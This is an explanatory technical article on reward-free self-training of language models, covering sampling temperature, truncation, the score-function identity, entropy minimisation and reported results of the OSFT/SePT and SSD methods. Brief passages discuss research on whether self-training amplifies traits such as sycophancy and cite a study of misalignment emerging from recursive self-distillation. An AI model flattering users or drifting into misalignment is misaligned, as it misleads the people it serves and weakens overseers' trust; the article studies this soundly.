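# Reward-free self-training of language models: what it amplifies and what that means for oversight

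## What it means to train a model on its own answers

Reward-free self-training is a way of improving a language model using only the model itself and a list of questions. A training program has the model answer each question, usually once, and then trains the model to imitate those answers. The program uses no grader, answer key or stronger model, so wrong answers go into the training set along with right ones. Since October 2025, at least two research groups have reported that models get better at mathematics or at writing code this way. This result seems strange because the procedure never supplies any information about which answers are right.

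### How a model writes an answer

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question and whatever part of the answer already exists, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

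Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likely tokens. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 they become 87%, 12% and 2%, and at 2 they flatten to 51%, 31% and 19%. The order never changes, and no token's probability drops to zero.

Truncation removes some tokens entirely. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 2 in the same example, at a temperature of 1, the third token disappears and the other two rise to 73% and 27%. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share p. A share of 90% keeps the same two tokens here, but the size of the set varies from one position in a text to the next. It may hold a single token where the model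 is nearly certain and hundreds where many continuations are plausible.

### Counting success when answers vary

Because the draws are random, a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so any score depends on how many attempts the test allows. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The obvious way to compute it is to sample k answers per question and look. That turns out to be noisy, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, replaced it with an estimator that has since become standard. They sample a larger number n of answers, count the c correct ones, and compute for each question

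$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k answers, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. With 10 samples of which 3 are correct, pass@1 is 30%. Of the 252 ways to pick five answers, 21 contain no correct one, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Chen and colleagues showed that treating the measured success rate as exact underestimates pass@k on average. In this example, that method gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

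A model can solve far more problems with many attempts than with one. Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, solved 28.8% of Chen and colleagues' 164 Python problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The best temperature also depends on k, the number of samples. For one of their smaller models it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since a hundred nearly identical attempts are little better than one. A change that makes a model more reliable on the first try can therefore leave its pass@100 unchanged or even lower it.

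### What fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of texts. In supervised fine-tuning each item pairs a question q with a response o, and the program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its logits, to make o more probable given q. It does this by reducing a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

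The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the model with parameters θ assigns to token t of the response, given the question and all earlier tokens. A token at 50% adds 0.69 to the loss and a token at 1% adds 4.6, so unexpected tokens have the largest effect on training. At each position, the training step raises the logit of the token in the response and lowers the logits of all the others. This is likelihood training, and its formula has no term for whether the response is true, so training on a response that ends in a wrong sum makes that wrong sum more likely.

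### The basic loop

The barest version of the loop comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Online SFT for LLM Reasoning*, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. It has four steps:

1. Take a batch of questions, in their main experiments mathematics problems.
2. Have the current model write one response to each question.
3. Fine-tune the model on all of these responses, whatever their quality.
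4. Go back to the first step with the updated model, so that the next batch of responses comes from the latest version.

The generator is the model that writes the responses, and the student is the model that trains on them. In the basic loop, one model fills both roles, and the fourth step, data refresh, keeps the generator up to date. Other set-ups freeze the generator or train a fresh copy of the starting model on its responses.

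The loop also involves three temperatures. The sampling temperature applies when the generator writes, the training temperature when the program computes the loss, and the evaluation temperature when somebody tests the result. Li and colleagues sampled at 0.6 for models that specialise in mathematics and at 0.9 for others, and kept the training temperature at 1. The model has something to learn only because the sampling and training temperatures differ. Labels in the literature can mislead. For example, *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses $T_{\text{train}}$ for the sampling temperature at which the training data are generated.

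### What judges the answer

Many methods train a model on text it wrote itself. The quickest way to tell them apart is by how they choose which answers to train on.

Correctness filtering uses an answer key to decide which of a model's answers to train on. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a six-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning for questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning only where it led to the right answer. Where the model failed, they showed it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and then deleted the hint from the training example. Each round of fine-tuning started again from the original model. The final model scored 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, compared with 73.0% for a model thirty times larger that had trained on the answers directly. Because the key checks only the final answer, bad reasoning that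 reaches the right answer also gets into the training data.

Reinforcement learning uses such a check to learn from both correct and wrong answers. DeepSeek introduced one method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and developers now often run it with a verifier. The program samples a group of answers to one question and gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

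A majority vote can replace the answer key when selecting training data. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, sampled 32 lines of reasoning per question from a Google model with 540 billion parameters and kept every one that reached the most common answer. One of their examples asks for the cost of a restaurant meal with a $10 appetizer, four main courses at $20 each and a 20% tip. Two of three samples reach $108. The third omits the appetizer and reaches $96, so it is excluded from the training data. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training raised accuracy from 74.4% to 82.1%, with test answers chosen by majority vote both before and after. The most common answer can be wrong, so the method relies on agreement tracking accuracy. On the GSM8K training questions, larger majorities were more often right.

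An intrinsic reward is a score that the training program computes from the model itself. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) replaced the verifier's reward in GRPO with the model's confidence in its own answer, and matched standard GRPO on mathematics benchmarks. The reward can also be agreement among samples or low entropy, which means that the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), training on these rewards often recovers most of the improvement that comes from training with true answers.

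*DeepSeekMath* describes every training method as multiplying the update for each token by a coefficient, and all of the methods here fit that description. Filtering uses a coefficient of one for the answers it keeps and zero for the rest. GRPO uses positive and negative coefficients, whether the reward comes from a verifier or from the model's confidence. In plain supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is always one, and the same is true of the basic loop. Each response therefore counts the same, and the loop needs only one per question because it never compares responses. Li and colleagues sampled eight responses per question for their GRPO comparison runs.

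Cue-conditioned self-distillation is a less obvious relative, since it has no judge either. The same model plays teacher and student. The teacher sees the question together with some extra context, the student sees the question alone, and training pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In one of the two versions that Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, define, the student writes a response y to a question x, and the loss adds up, over the tokens of that response,

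$$\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

where f is the extra context and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the other version the teacher writes the response. The context is often something useful. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared a full reference solution with a critique that went through the student's own reasoning step by step, and the critique produced scores about five points higher. But the method will run on any context at all, including the sentence "I like Owls", which Abdel Sadek and colleagues used. The context is where the learning signal comes from. In the basic loop the generator and the student see exactly the same text, and the signal has to come from the way the program samples.

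Researchers disagree about whether self-training needs a judge. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), in which the model checks its own solutions before training on them, reports that training on the unchecked solutions can worsen performance.

### Where the idea came from

Self-training is decades older than today's language models. He, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation*, trace it back to work by Scudder in 1965. In the classic recipe, as Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Self-Training*, a classifier trains on a small set of labelled examples, labels a larger unlabelled set, adds its most confident labels to the original data, and trains again. Without a confidence threshold, Amini and colleagues point out, the classifier would label everything in the first round, and the retrained version would perform exactly like the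 old one. Another long-standing worry was that self-training would reinforce the classifier's mistakes unless a good share of its guesses were right.

Results that did not fit this picture began to appear before the current wave of self-training research. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained students with the same design as their teachers, and the students outperformed the teachers on images and text. The students still had information from outside the teacher, though, because they learned from the true labels as well as the teacher's probabilities.

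He et al. came closer to the modern loop. They had a translation model translate new English sentences into German, trained it on its own translations, and then trained it once more on the real sentence pairs. Training on its own translations raised its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, from 15.6 to 16.5, and the last step raised it to 17.5. The group called the first gain surprising because no new information seemed to have entered. They traced most of the gain to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but not during generation. When they removed dropout and sampled the translations in the ordinary way, training on the model's own output left the score almost unchanged at 15.5. The old argument therefore held for pure self-imitation, and the gain depended on some mismatch between how the model generated and how it was trained.

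Li and colleagues applied the loop to mathematical reasoning in October 2025 and called the method online supervised fine-tuning (OSFT). In a later revision of the paper, they renamed it SePT and compared the trained model with the starting model at its best evaluation temperature, which is a harder standard than its default temperature. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Apple published simple self-distillation (SSD), which raised one model's pass@1 on a set of recent programming problems from 42.4% to 55.3%. SSD uses both temperature and truncation when sampling. It skips the fourth step of the loop, so the starting model writes all of the roughly ten thousand responses at once and the generator never changes. The Apple group removed empty responses and one-line stubs but did not test the code.

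### Two meanings of "preference"

Li and colleagues explain their results by saying that training strengthens the model's "existing preference", which it acquired in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. "Preference" here means only that the model gives one token, or one response, a higher probability than another. For example, a model that gives one token a probability of 67% and another 24% has a token preference for the first.

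In ordinary speech a preference is closer to a value or a disposition. The nearest thing in a language model is a trait, a tendency that shows across many responses, such as flattering the user, leaning to one political side or refusing harmful requests. A procedure that amplifies a model's existing preferences does not necessarily amplify its traits. Suppose a model flatters the user 30% of the time, and the first token of its response determines whether it does. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares every token's probability and rescales the results. If a single token, with the remaining 70%, leads to all the frank answers, flattery falls to about 16% of the samples. If ten tokens lead to frank answers, with 7% each, the flattering token is the most likely one and flattery rises to about 65%. The most likely token gains probability in both cases, but whether flattery rises or falls depends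 on how many tokens lead to frank answers.

Experiments do not show an automatic link either. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy and misanthropy, then fine-tuned each generation on the previous one's output. Under plain fine-tuning, the traits mostly held steady or faded. However, they trained every generation from the same initial model, whereas the basic loop keeps training a single model, so parameter changes can accumulate across rounds.

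## How a difference in temperature creates a learning signal

The basic loop trains the model only on answers it could already write. Each training step still changes the parameters, but these changes cancel on average if the program samples and trains at the same temperature. Li and colleagues base their explanation of the loop on this cancellation and on how a difference between the two temperatures prevents it.

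### Why the average update is zero

Fix one question and let $\pi_\theta(o)$ be the probability that the model gives to response o. Training on o moves the parameters along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o)$, the direction that raises the log probability of o fastest. When the model itself wrote the response, o turns up with probability $\pi_\theta(o)$, so the average direction is

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o)\big] = \sum_o \pi_\theta(o)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(o)}{\pi_\theta(o)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_o \pi_\theta(o) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

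The first step uses the rule that the derivative of a function's logarithm is the function's derivative divided by the function. The probability in the numerator comes from the sampling and the one in the denominator comes from the loss, and they cancel. This leaves the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. This result is called the score-function identity because statisticians call the gradient of a log probability the score.

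Likely answers appear more often in the training data, but each appearance has less effect, so frequency alone gives them no advantage on average. Suppose the next token is A, B or C, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Leaving aside the step size, training on a token raises its logit by one minus its probability and lowers each other token's logit by that other token's probability. C's logit rises by 0.8 one time in five and falls by 0.2 the other four times. A's logit rises by 0.5 half the time and falls by 0.5 the other half. The average change is zero for both.

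The same cancellation occurs whenever sampling and the loss use the same temperature. The expected update is zero at 0.6, just as it is at 1. *Tempering Does Not Commute with Diffusion* (2026) proves that exact self-sampling also has no systematic first-order gradient in diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise in steps.

The model still changes in a single run, because each step uses a finite batch. In 64 draws from the three-token example, A comes up 32 times on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A batch with 36 As raises A's probability a little, so the next batch comes from a model that favours A slightly more. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, also divides each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, so gradients that are pure noise can still produce sizeable steps.

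Whether such accidents fade or pile up depends on the generator. Li and colleagues work out the expected gradient when the student's parameters have moved by u from a common starting point and the generator's by v. For small movements it is approximately

$$-F\,(u - v)$$

where F is the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how strongly each change in the parameters affects the model's probabilities. With a frozen generator, v stays at zero and the gradient pulls a wandering student back. With data refresh, the generator moves along with the student, u and v are equal at the start of each round, and there is no pull. The parameters can then wander like a random walk, with no tendency to get better or worse at mathematics.

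### What colder sampling changes

Now let the program sample at temperature $\tau_s$ and compute the loss at a different temperature $\tau_t$. The log probability of token i in the loss is

$$\log p_{\tau_t}(i) = \frac{z_i}{\tau_t} - \log \sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau_t)$$

Its derivative with respect to the logit of token k is $(1 - p_{\tau_t}(k))/\tau_t$ if k is the sampled token and $-p_{\tau_t}(k)/\tau_t$ if it is not. Token k comes up with probability $p_{\tau_s}(k)$, so averaging over the draws gives the expected update to its logit, up to the step size:

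$$\frac{p_{\tau_s}(k) - p_{\tau_t}(k)}{\tau_t}$$

The negative gradient of the expected loss with respect to the logits is the sampling distribution minus the training distribution, divided by the training temperature. If the two temperatures are equal, it is zero for every token. If the sampling temperature is lower, the most likely token has a higher probability under the sampling distribution than under the training distribution, so training raises its logit.

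For the same three tokens, suppose the training temperature is 1 and the sampling temperature is 0.6. Sampling at 0.6 raises each probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescales the results, which turns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into about 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13. The expected updates are therefore +0.11 for A, −0.04 for B and −0.07 for C. More than one token can gain probability. With starting probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the same temperatures give about 0.50, 0.41 and 0.08, so the first two tokens rise and the third falls.

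The program would compute the same update whether A or B leads to the right answer. The update helps if A is the right token, but if B is, it lowers the model's chance of choosing B from 30% towards 26%.

In the formula, any mismatch between the sampling and training distributions creates a learning signal, including a mismatch caused by truncation instead of temperature. The formula also treats logits as if they could be adjusted separately in each context. But training adjusts parameters that all contexts share, so a change made at one point in one answer also affects other contexts.

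### What an exact fit would produce

One gradient step moves the model in a certain direction, but it is also possible to work out where the training would end if it ran to completion on one generator's responses. Li and colleagues rewrite the loss, summed over each response, as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = C + \sum_{\zeta} d(\zeta)\, \text{KL}\big(b(\cdot \mid \zeta)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid \zeta)\big)$$

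Here ζ is a context, meaning the question plus the part of the answer written so far, and d(ζ) is how often the generator is expected to reach it. The distribution b is the generator's at the sampling temperature, $p_\theta$ is the student's at the training temperature, and C does not depend on the student. Each KL term is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions match. If the student could match the generator in every context independently, its new logits would be

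$$z^* = \frac{\tau_t}{\tau_s}\, z_{\text{old}} + c$$

where c is the same for all tokens in a context and so has no effect on the probabilities. With temperatures of 0.6 and 1, the logits grow by a factor of 1.67. When the loop repeats with the new model as generator, the ratios multiply.

| Exact rounds at 0.6 | Logits multiplied by | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
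| 1 | 1.67 | 61% | 26% | 13% |
| 2 | 2.78 | 76% | 18% | 6% |
| 3 | 4.63 | 90% | 8% | 1% |
| 5 | 12.86 | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Ten exact rounds would multiply the logits by about 165, and the model would almost never produce anything but its top token. Real runs go through hundreds of rounds without reaching that point, mainly because each round falls far short of an exact fit. In the mathematics experiments, each round has 128 responses and two small optimisation steps. The revised recipe also closes the temperature gap during training. Over the first two of three passes through the questions, the sampling temperature rises linearly from its starting value, 0.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to 1. It stays at 1 for the third pass, so the temperature gap no longer supplies any signal.

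With an exact fit, the trained model is the starting model at a lower temperature. Lowering the starting model's temperature when it answers would give the same behaviour without training. So this result explains why training makes a model more certain, but not how a trained model could beat the starting model at its best temperature.

If training on samples drawn at temperature $\tau_s$ divides the logits by $\tau_s$, and evaluation at $\tau_{\text{eval}}$ divides them again by $\tau_{\text{eval}}$, the score should depend only on the product of the two temperatures. Zhang and colleagues tested this prediction on programming problems with Qwen3-30B-Instruct, using sampling temperatures from 0.5 to 2, evaluation temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5, and no truncation when sampling. A simple curve in the product accounted for 75% of the variation in scores, which is a good fit for such a crude theory.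 The curve peaked at a product of about 1.2, so the best combination on these problems was slightly hotter than the starting model.

Lowering the temperature at every token is also different from favouring the most likely complete responses. Suppose the first token is X with a probability of 60% or Y with 40%. After X there are three equally likely endings, and after Y there is only one. The response that starts with Y is the most likely, at 40%, since each response that starts with X has 20%. Sampling every token at a temperature of 0.5 cuts the Y response from 40% to 31%, because X becomes more likely at the first token. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses and rescaling would instead raise it to 57%. The loop sharpens token by token, so it can make the model's most likely response less likely.

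### When likelier tokens are better tokens

Cooling can help or hurt, and Li and colleagues derive a formula for which it will be. Let V(a) be the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer if the next token is a and the model then continues in some fixed way. Let α be the ratio $\tau_t/\tau_s$, which is above 1 when sampling is colder. The chance of success under the colder distribution b, minus the chance under the original distribution p, is

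$$\mathbb{E}_b[V] - \mathbb{E}_p[V] = \frac{\text{Cov}_p\big(V,\; p^{\alpha-1}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_p\big[p^{\alpha-1}\big]}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends on the covariance in the numerator, which is positive when more probable tokens also tend to have a higher chance of success. If only B leads to a correct answer in the three-token example, the formula gives −0.04, the drop from 30% to 26%.

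The covariance includes every token, so cooling can raise the chance of success even if the best token loses probability. Suppose A leads to a correct answer 40% of the time, B 70% and C 10%, and the overall chance of success before cooling is 43%. Cooling to 0.6 takes probability away from B, the best choice, but takes more from C, the worst, and overall success rises slightly to 43.8%. Over a whole answer, the effect is the sum of the effects in each context, weighted by how often the colder model reaches that context. Cooling may therefore lead to worse choices of method and still improve overall success by reducing errors in the arithmetic that follows.

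Measurements suggest that the covariance is positive for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. Lowering the untrained model's evaluation temperature from 1 to 0.3 raises its average pass@1 on six benchmarks from 12.5% to 22.7%. Li and colleagues also tested this more directly. They cut the model's solutions off at a point where the next token was uncertain and had the untrained model finish them at different temperatures. Cooling only the next token to 0.6 raised the share of correct answers by 2.5 points (95% interval −1.0 to 6.3), and cooling everything after the cut raised it by 3.5 points (0.6 to 6.6). For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they cooled only to 0.9, the gains were 1.9 and 1.0 points respectively, and both intervals included zero. The test used only 60 questions, which is enough to show that cooling the rest of an answer helps the Qwen model but not to determine whether the two models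 differ.

The results differ on code, where the untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct did best overall at a temperature of 1.2, out of six that Li and colleagues tried. They then reversed the training recipe by sampling at a higher temperature than the training temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable and the likeliest ones less probable. The first version of their paper had called this destructive and argued that sampling must be colder for learning to be stable. On code, a short hot run beat the untrained model at its best tested temperature by 1.3 points on a combined score, and a repeat beat it by 1.2. Both intervals include zero, so the gain over a well-tuned starting model is unproven. With both models at a temperature of 1, the gains were 1.6 and 1.8 points, and both intervals were above zero. But extending the hot run from 16 rounds to 64 lowered the score from about 56% to 27%.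 The original warning was therefore wrong about short hot runs, though it holds for this longer one.

### The link to entropy minimisation

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and about 1.03 nats when three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to reduce entropy directly on their own unlabelled outputs and reported better results in mathematics, physics and coding. Their method looks unlike imitation because the loss does not reward a token for having appeared in a sample.

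For small temperature gaps, the two methods turn out to push in the same direction. A step that reduces entropy changes the logit of token i in proportion to

$$p_i\,(\log p_i + H)$$

If the training temperature is 1 and sampling is very slightly colder, then α is 1 + ε. The expected update from imitation is the difference between the sampling and training distributions, which is ε times that same expression, plus terms of order ε². The expression is positive when $p_i$ is greater than $e^{-H}$. Since $e^{H}$ can be read as the effective number of options, a token gains probability when it has more than an equal share among that many options. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, there are effectively 2.8 options and the threshold is about 0.36, so only A gains. With 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the threshold is almost the same, but the first two tokens gain.

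*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports a matching pattern in real models. Training on a single unlabelled example for about ten steps shifted the logits to favour tokens that already had high probability.

Imitation and entropy reduction agree less as the temperature gap widens, although in the three-token example they are still close at a sampling temperature of 0.6, where B supplies 37% of A's gain under imitation and 31% under entropy reduction. A deeper difference is that imitating a fixed generator stops once the student matches it, while entropy reduction continues until the model is certain of every token.

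Li and colleagues compared the two losses on the same text. A model that had already been through their loop wrote 38,400 responses, and they trained two fresh copies of the starting model on them, one to imitate the tokens and the other to reduce its own entropy at each position. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, pass@1 was nearly identical, at 67.1% for imitation and 66.9% for entropy reduction. With eight attempts per problem, imitation solved 87.4% and entropy reduction 83.2%, a difference of 4.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 6.6). This gap is consistent with the entropy loss having pushed the student further towards repeating itself, but the comparison did not test that explanation.

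### How averaging over tokens favours short answers

The score-function identity requires the loss to sum the terms for every token in a response. Training programs often divide that sum by the number of response tokens in the batch, as Li and colleagues did in their experiments with different generators. That number is random and depends on what the model wrote, so dividing by it can create a signal even at equal temperatures.

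Their smallest example has just two possible responses. With probability p the model writes one token and stops, and with probability 1 − p it writes two. A single logit decides between them, and the second token of the longer response is certain, so it adds nothing to the gradient. Training on the short response moves the logit up by 1 − p, and training on the long one moves it down by p. With a summed loss, the average is

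$$p(1-p) - (1-p)p = 0$$

With an averaged loss, the program divides the long response's contribution by two, its number of tokens:

$$p(1-p) - \frac{(1-p)p}{2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{2}$$

This is positive whenever both responses are possible. At p = 0.5 it is 0.125, so the short response becomes more likely on average even though nothing marks it as better. More generally, at equal temperatures the expected update is in the direction that most increases the average of one divided by the number of tokens in the batch, which favors shorter batches.

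The effect on a single step is much weaker in a realistic batch. Suppose a batch has 64 responses, and 63 of them total 63,000 tokens. The program divides by 64,000 if the last response has 1,000 tokens and by 66,000 if it has 3,000, so each token in the shorter version counts only about 3% more. Still, the bias points the same way at every step, unlike the sampling noise. When sampling uses a lower temperature than training, this bias adds to the temperature effect, and an exact fit would raise the logits of tokens that tend to lead to short answers.

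Tests with a length limit can reward short answers, even though being short does not make an answer more likely to be right. On 128 problems from MATH-500 with a limit of 3,072 tokens, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a temperature of 0.3 averaged about 1,094 tokens per answer and hit the limit in 179 of 1,024 attempts. After training with the cold-to-one schedule, and evaluated at a temperature of 1, it averaged 696 tokens and hit the limit 16 times. These figures cannot show how much of the shortening came from token averaging, because the model also trained on colder samples.

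### The test with equal temperatures

If the temperature gap drives the learning, closing it should remove most of the gain. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B once with their cold-to-one schedule and once with both temperatures fixed at 1. They tested both models on six sets of mathematics problems and averaged pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 into one score.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@32 | Average score |
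|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, evaluation temperature 1 | 12.5 | 42.0 | 60.1 | 38.2 |
| Untrained, evaluation temperature 0.3 | 22.7 | 47.3 | 61.0 | 43.7 |
| Trained, both temperatures at 1 | 19.3 | 50.1 | 64.3 | 44.6 |
| Trained, sampling from 0.6 up to 1 | 39.5 | 57.7 | 67.9 | 55.0 |

The temperature gap accounts for 10.4 points of the average score. Three runs of the cold-to-one schedule that differed only in the order of the questions scored between 53.6 and 55.0, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference. Most of the improvement is on the first attempt. Pass@1 rises from 19.3% to 39.5%, while pass@32 rises by less than four points. A method that concentrates probability on what the model already favours should produce roughly this pattern. But the cold-to-one model also beats the untrained model sampled at a temperature of 0.3 by 11.3 points, which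 an exact fit in every context could not produce.

The equal-temperature run is harder to explain. The identity predicts no systematic change, but the model scored 44.6, compared with 38.2 for the untrained model at the same evaluation temperature. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues reported that equal-temperature runs brought no meaningful improvement and described the updates as noise without a direction. The revision does not establish what causes the 6.4-point difference.

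Token averaging is an obvious possible cause of the equal-temperature gain, because it gives the training a direction, but Li and colleagues state that their derivation does not show that it causes any gain. The gain could also come from selection. They picked the cold-to-one model by its average score on these same benchmarks, and if they picked the equal-temperature model the same way, they may have chosen a point where a random walk happened to score well.

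Sharpening alone explains the gains from equal-temperature training less well. Lowering the untrained model's sampling temperature to 0.3 raised pass@1 by 10.2 points and pass@32 by only 0.9, whereas equal-temperature training raised them by 6.8 and 4.2. The training run therefore helped more with repeated attempts than lowering the temperature did. Repeating the run several times with a summed loss and a stopping point fixed in advance would show whether the gain persists without token averaging or checkpoint selection.

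## How discarding unlikely tokens reshapes a model

Truncation creates a learning signal even without a temperature gap. If the generator discards a token to which the student still assigns probability, that token never appears in the training data, and the loss pushes its logit down at every step. Zhang and colleagues combined truncation with temperature in simple self-distillation (SSD) and reported much larger gains on programming problems than Li and colleagues found with temperature alone.

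### The Apple experiment

The Apple group applied SSD to six models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. Each model trained on one of its own untested solutions to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems. Three were instruct models, which answer fairly directly, and three were thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The main test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems from February to May 2025. The group sampled ten answers per problem.

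| Model | Sampling temperature | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@5 on hard problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 42.4 → 55.3 | 31.1 → 54.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 34.0 → 41.5 | 16.5 → 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 12.7 → 16.2 | 0.8 → 3.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (thinking) | 1.2 | 69.1 → 74.4 | 73.7 → 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 54.5 → 57.8 | 45.8 → 53.1 |
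| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 66.1 → 68.2 | 59.7 → 65.8 |

For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, pass@1 rose by 6.5 points on easy problems and 15.3 on hard ones. Pass@5 over all problems rose more than pass@1, from 53.5% to 71.6%. SSD probably did more than concentrate probability on the model's most likely answer, since that would have made the five attempts more alike. In the mathematics runs with colder sampling, by contrast, most of the gain came on the first attempt.

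The thinking models gained less than the instruct models, but this may be because they trained for only 300 steps, compared with 2,500, and sampled at milder temperatures.

The GPT-OSS result is the least reliable. The trained model was tested with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95, while the untrained one was tested without truncation, so part of the gain may come from the test settings. The Qwen models were tested with the same truncation before and after training. The reported GPT-OSS gain of 5.3 points also doesn't fit the breakdown by difficulty, which shows +3.3 on easy problems, −0.8 on medium ones and +1.7 on hard ones, because an average over those three groups can't rise by more than 3.3.

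Zhang and colleagues also searched over temperatures on LiveCodeBench v6, which may inflate the results there. On the 374 problems of the older v5 set, Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained 8.5 points, still a large gain for a model that received no information about which programs work.

Outside contest programming, the two 30-billion-parameter models changed little, but the smaller ones sometimes got worse. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 47.5% to 31.7% on a shell-scripting test. The Llama model fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the same AIME problems, often because it answered with a block of code instead of a number.

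### Locks and forks

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. A lock is a position where only one next token makes sense given the text so far. After "if n ==", for example, a particular value usually has to follow, though many other tokens still share a little probability. A fork is a position where several tokens are reasonable and lead to different solutions. A function body, for instance, might begin with a loop, a recursive call or a new data structure.

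Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 90% and ten wrong tokens have 1% each. At a fork, three good tokens have 30%, 30% and 20%, and twenty bad ones have 1% each. The table shows what truncation and cooling do to these probabilities.

| Sampling rule | Lock: right token | Fork: three good tokens | Fork: all bad tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90% | 30%, 30%, 20% | 20% |
| Top-p 0.8 | 100% | 37.5%, 37.5%, 25% | 0% |
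| Temperature 0.5 | 99.9% | 40.5%, 40.5%, 18.0% | 0.9% |
| Top-p 0.8, then temperature 0.5 | 100% | 40.9%, 40.9%, 18.2% | 0% |

The same top-p of 0.8 keeps one token at the lock and three at the fork. Lowering the temperature removes the bad tokens almost as well, but it also leaves the third good token with a probability of 18% instead of 25%. If that token begins the only solution that runs fast enough, that solution becomes harder to find.

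Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities of the good tokens at the fork, but it also makes the right token at the lock less likely. At a temperature of 2 with no truncation, the right token's probability falls to 49%. Programs contain many locks, and even with a 90% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting ten in a row right is only 35%. A single temperature for the whole program is therefore a compromise between accuracy at the locks and variety at the forks, which the Apple group calls the precision-exploration conflict.

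### The three parts of the loss

The loss in SSD is the ordinary one, but rewriting it shows how the sampling settings act on the student. In a given context, let S be the set of tokens the generator keeps, q the generator's distribution over them, and K the total probability the student gives to S. If T is the sampling temperature and the training temperature is 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log K + (1-T)\,H_{1/T}(p_S) + T\,\text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p_{S,T}\big) + C$$

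Here $p_S$ is the student's distribution over the kept tokens, rescaled to sum to 1; $p_{S,T}$ is that distribution at temperature $T$; and $C$ does not depend on the student.

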